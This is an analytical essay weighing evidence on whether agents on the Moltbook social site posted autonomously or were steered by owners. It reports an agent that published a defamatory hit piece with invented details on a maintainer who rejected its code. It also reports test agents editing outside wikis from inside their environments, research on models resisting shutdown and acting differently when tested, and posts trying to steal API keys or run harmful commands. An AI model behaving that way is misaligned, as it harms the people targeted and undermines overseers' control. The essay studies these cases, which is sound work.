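Li's dates for the outage are also inconsistent. Li has the site going down at about 17:35 UTC on 31 January and returning at about 13:25 on 3 February, which is nearly 68 hours, not 44. A start on 1 February would give 44 hours and fit Wiz's testing of the live site late on 31 January. The wrong date is probably a mistake in the write-up, but Li used it to divide the data into periods before and after the outage. Li produced the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warned that errors might remain.

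Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either. A person can write a week of posts and have a script publish one every four hours, and Li concedes that a careful operator could imitate a heartbeat this way. The accounts labelled autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, while an agent posting every four hours would post six times. Some of these accounts may have been on the later half-hour schedule, and others may never have been OpenClaw agents. Li took the mechanical timing of the four busy commenters as evidence of a person with a script.

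The earlier version of Li's paper seemed to contain other evidence to support the timing test. Li reported that owners with no followers on X were more common among the most irregular accounts (28.5%) than among the most regular (18.3%), and that signs of promotion and task completion also rose with irregularity. In the newest version, neither ownership nor content has any meaningful association with timing. Li now describes them as separate dimensions of behaviour, which is possible, but it leaves the timing test without independent support.

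Li had no posts of known origin to check the labels against, and suggests an experiment with agents whose prompts the researchers know. Without such an experiment, a high CoV is good evidence that an account posted in bursts but doesn't reliably show why.

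## What did this mean for claims that the agents acted on their own?

The boldest claims date from the site's first weekend. On Friday 30 January Bill Lee, a board member of the crypto firm BitGo, wrote on X, "We're in the singularity", and Elon Musk answered, "Yeah". The next day Musk made his remark about the singularity's "very early stages" in reply to Andrej Karpathy. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, defines the singularity as a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control and improves itself. Musk gave no argument for seeing Moltbook as a step towards it. Even if agents had started every post unprompted, that would only have shown that they could run a forum unsupervised, not that they could improve themselves.

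Karpathy made the narrower claim that the agents' "self-organizing" behaviour resembled the start of a science-fiction "takeoff", meaning sudden, runaway growth in AI's abilities. After people accused him of hype, he conceded that the site was full of spam and scams and that a lot of the activity was "explicitly prompted and fake". Fortune reports that he also called it a "dumpster fire".

Karpathy retracted only part of what he had said. Field quotes him as maintaining that each agent was fairly capable, with its own context, data and tools, and that a network of so many was unprecedented. He expected the effects of such networks to be hard to predict, though he doubted that a coordinated "skynet", the hostile AI of the Terminator films, was forming. The weakest part of his argument was the network's size, which he put at 150,000 agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz,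 2026) found only 6,159 that had posted or commented by the morning of 31 January.

Karpathy's warning about security has held up better. *When Agents Talk* classed 3,378 posts as malicious, including attempts to steal API keys and to make agents run harmful commands on their owners' computers. An agent that obeys such a post can do damage whether a person or a program wrote the post.

### Were the owners pulling the strings?

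*On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's judgement that even the posts written by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy". Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agent systems for businesses, told the magazine, "From setup to prompting to publishing, nothing happens without explicit human direction."

Greyling is right about setup, since a person installs the agent and sends it to Moltbook. He is wrong about publishing, because on a heartbeat visit the agent posts without showing anyone a draft. His claim about prompting holds only if a standing instruction amounts to dictating a post. An owner who dictates a post knows every word in advance, and one who asks for something about encryption at least knows the subject. An owner who tells the agent to go viral knows neither the words nor the subject, which could turn out to be a religion the agent founded overnight.

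Scott Alexander searched X for people describing their Moltbook prompts. The four examples he reports in *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* are mostly variants of "go viral" or "be crazy". He warns that four is a small number and that people with more specific prompts might not mention them. People prompted the posts that came from instructions like these, but didn't choose their topics.

*When Agents Talk* can be quoted by either side. It describes the agents as "closer to directed personas than independent actors" and says that owners determine their beliefs and topics. But it also says that some owners may direct their agents precisely while others leave "significant latitude", and that instructions can spread between agents until no single person controls the outcome. 10a Labs analysed public posts, not owners' configuration files, so its remarks about latitude are informed guesses.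 Still, it is more plausible that agents had some latitude, because a page about an agent's personality can't determine how it will answer a post its owner has never seen.

Greyling has also argued that new ideas seemed to emerge on Moltbook because thousands of people were testing similar configurations at once. That could well explain why so many agents sounded alike, but agents with similar configurations would also sound alike if their owners had left them running unattended.

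Petar Radanliev, an AI and cybersecurity specialist at the University of Oxford, more carefully called the activity "automated coordination, not self-directed decision-making", according to DESIblitz. That description allows for posts that nobody told an agent to write. The agents made small decisions, such as whether to post and which thread to answer, but people had sent them to Moltbook and given them their purpose. "Coordination" may be too strong a word, since the agents rarely answered one another.

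The crudest version of the puppetry theory, that people typed most of the comments, is very hard to believe. Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that there were too many comments, arriving too quickly, for people to have typed them. When he was writing, at half past three in the morning, several new submolts were appearing every minute. Holtz's data support his argument. Among posts that received any comments, the median wait for the first was 24 seconds. Alexander's own agent also wrote comments much like the others, which further suggests that people didn't type most of them.

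De Marzo and colleagues likewise argue that people could not have controlled each interaction in a collection of 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. That volume is a good argument that people didn't type everything by hand, but a person can use a script to post as much as they like. They set aside 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded with comments, which held about half of all the comments collected.

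### Were the agents just imitating Reddit?

The programmer Simon Willison and The Economist took a milder sceptical view. They accepted that agents often posted unprompted but held that the agents were mostly repeating the sort of thing they had read in training. Alexander noted that Reddit is one of the main sources of training text, so models should be unusually good at sounding like Redditors. Fortune applied the argument to the posts that had frightened people most, in which bots asked for private channels. People online often ask each other to move to private messages, and the bots may have been copying them.

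Holtz tested whether the agents were conversing. In the site's first three and a half days, 93.5% of comments received no reply. When one agent replied to another, the other had ever replied to it only about 20% of the time, compared with 30% to 70% on some human networks. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of messages, and just seven texts, including advertisements for a Trump-themed cryptocurrency, accounted for 16.1% of everything posted.

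The duplicates are poor evidence of imitation. A model playing a Redditor would vary its wording, and Holtz found that messages which weren't exact copies shared little vocabulary. Verbatim repetition on this scale looks more like scripted spam. The missing replies are better evidence, but about half of the comments dated from 30 January alone and Holtz stopped collecting the next morning, so an agent that visited every four hours would have had only a few chances to answer them.

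More time did not make the conversations much deeper. In eight months of data, De Marzo and colleagues found that the longest chain of replies in discussions of at least 25 comments was typically three comments and rarely more than seven, however large the discussion grew.

In other respects, they found that Moltbook behaved much like a human site. A few posts attracted a huge share of the comments. Interest faded about as fast as on Twitter, with a ten-hour-old post gaining comments roughly a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. Upvotes were the main exception. A post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but had only about six times as many on Moltbook.

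These results are compatible with Holtz's, since he also found human-like patterns in the network as a whole. He points out that such patterns arise in many non-social systems, so they can't show that the agents were socialising, let alone acting independently.

A later case shows that crowds of agents can form when each one mostly writes where others have just written. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied agents that OpenAI was testing on timed research questions in May and June. The agents discovered that they could edit some small German wikis from inside their test environments, and began leaving questions and answers there for other agents taking the same test. Some pages drew crowds, but most drew hardly any agents. The paper reproduced this pattern with a model in which each arriving agent started a new page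 26% of the time and otherwise wrote on the page of an edit picked at random from the last 100. The model predicted that 2.8% of pages would attract at least 20 agents, close to the actual 3.1%.

Yet these agents used a wiki and helped each other without being asked, even while copying heavily. Evidence that Moltbook's agents imitated Reddit therefore weakens the case that their posts revealed hidden wishes, but it doesn't show whether anyone told them to post.

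### Real causes and real effects

Alexander suggested asking whether agents' posts have real causes and effects, and setting aside whether the agents mean what they say. He imagined an agent complaining that it hates its life because its human is making it work on a cryptocurrency site.

One could look for a real cause by checking whether the agent is working on such a site at all, and whether it complains more when the code is full of bugs or the owner keeps changing the requirements. A real effect might show up the next day, if the owner tells the agent to make some money and suggests either another crypto site or an online shop. If the agent is now more likely to pick the shop, its bad experience has changed its behaviour. Alexander argues that "annoyed" would then be a natural description of the agent, whether or not it feels anything.

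Most of the evidence for this test would be on the owner's computer, but sometimes a post can be checked from outside. One agent thanked another for a tip and said it "used to spend weeks" debating software designs. Alexander realised this had to be invented, because the Moltbook agents had existed for only a few weeks. Another agent, Emma, told a story from the previous year. Alexander doubted it, as did other agents, but he then found an eight-month-old Reddit comment by Emma's owner that confirmed the story and named the assistant as Emma. He could not work out how the agent knew about it, and the owner may have suggested the post.

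Effects were scarcer. The best example Alexander found was an agent that offered a dollar in cryptocurrency to any agent that reviewed a product and posted about it, and at least one seems to have been paid. More ambitious plans failed. One agent called for agents to strike on 1 March by switching to open-source models for 24 hours, and only two others had offered to join when he wrote. His verdict was "not too real yet". The most successful religions were exceptions, but he guessed that people were keeping those going. He admitted he had no conclusive evidence for this, and his guess contradicted an owner who said his agent had founded Crustafarianism while the owner slept.

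The test is separate from the question of who wrote a post. An advertisement that a person dictated can have real effects if agents act on it, and an agent can write an entirely fictional post without any prompting.

Alexander blamed the abandoned projects on the models' limited stamina. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, succeeded half the time on tasks that took a skilled person about four hours. Alexander expected that length to double every five months, but it has grown faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. February's remarks about what agents could not do are out of date, but the new figures do not make February's posts any more autonomous. The 27-hour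 figure measures persistence rather than initiative, because people gave METR's models their tasks.

### What evidence can settle who was responsible?

Harlan Stewart, who had traced two of the viral posts to marketers, told Field that AI scheming "is a real thing that we should care about". A scheming system covertly pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. He pointed to research in which OpenAI models had tried to avoid being shut down and Anthropic models had seemed to behave differently when they noticed they were being tested. But he thought Moltbook was "just not a very clean experiment", because people could steer their agents with prompts that nobody else saw.

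An incident that same February came with much better evidence. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting program, as a volunteer. As he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code, and he rejected it because the project requires human involvement in new contributions. The agent then researched him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details. Willison described the agent as "autonomous enough" to respond to a rejection this way.

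The agent's owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, called the project a "social experiment". The owner said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs and to blog often about its work, but had not ordered the attack or read it before it went up. They had usually answered its questions with messages like "you respond, dont ask me". They also published its SOUL.md, which called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" and not to be an asshole. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone.

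In The Shamblog's follow-up, *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the owner had ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person had been posing as an AI. The code submission, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts followed one another too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. The agent's prose was also polished, while its owner's was full of mistakes. The owner's statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", almost certainly missing a "not" that would reverse the meaning.

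This is strong evidence that a human didn't write the text, but weaker evidence that no human instructed the agent. The owner could have sent the agent a one-line order at any time in those 59 hours, and the public record on GitHub would look the same. Shambaugh acknowledges that the owner can't be verified and could have made up the SOUL.md. He also supports his 5% by citing a finding that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. That appears to be Li's figure for accounts with irregular timing, which is not a share of activity, though Shambaugh says it might include prompted agents.

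Even so, the matplotlib case is far better documented than any of Moltbook's famous posts. The rejection that prompted the agent's attack and the order of events are public, and the attack had a real target. If the owner is telling the truth, the case also contradicts Greyling's claim that nothing happens without explicit human direction. The agent's session transcript, with the time of every message from its owner, could settle the matter, but the owner released a personality file and a description of their messages instead.
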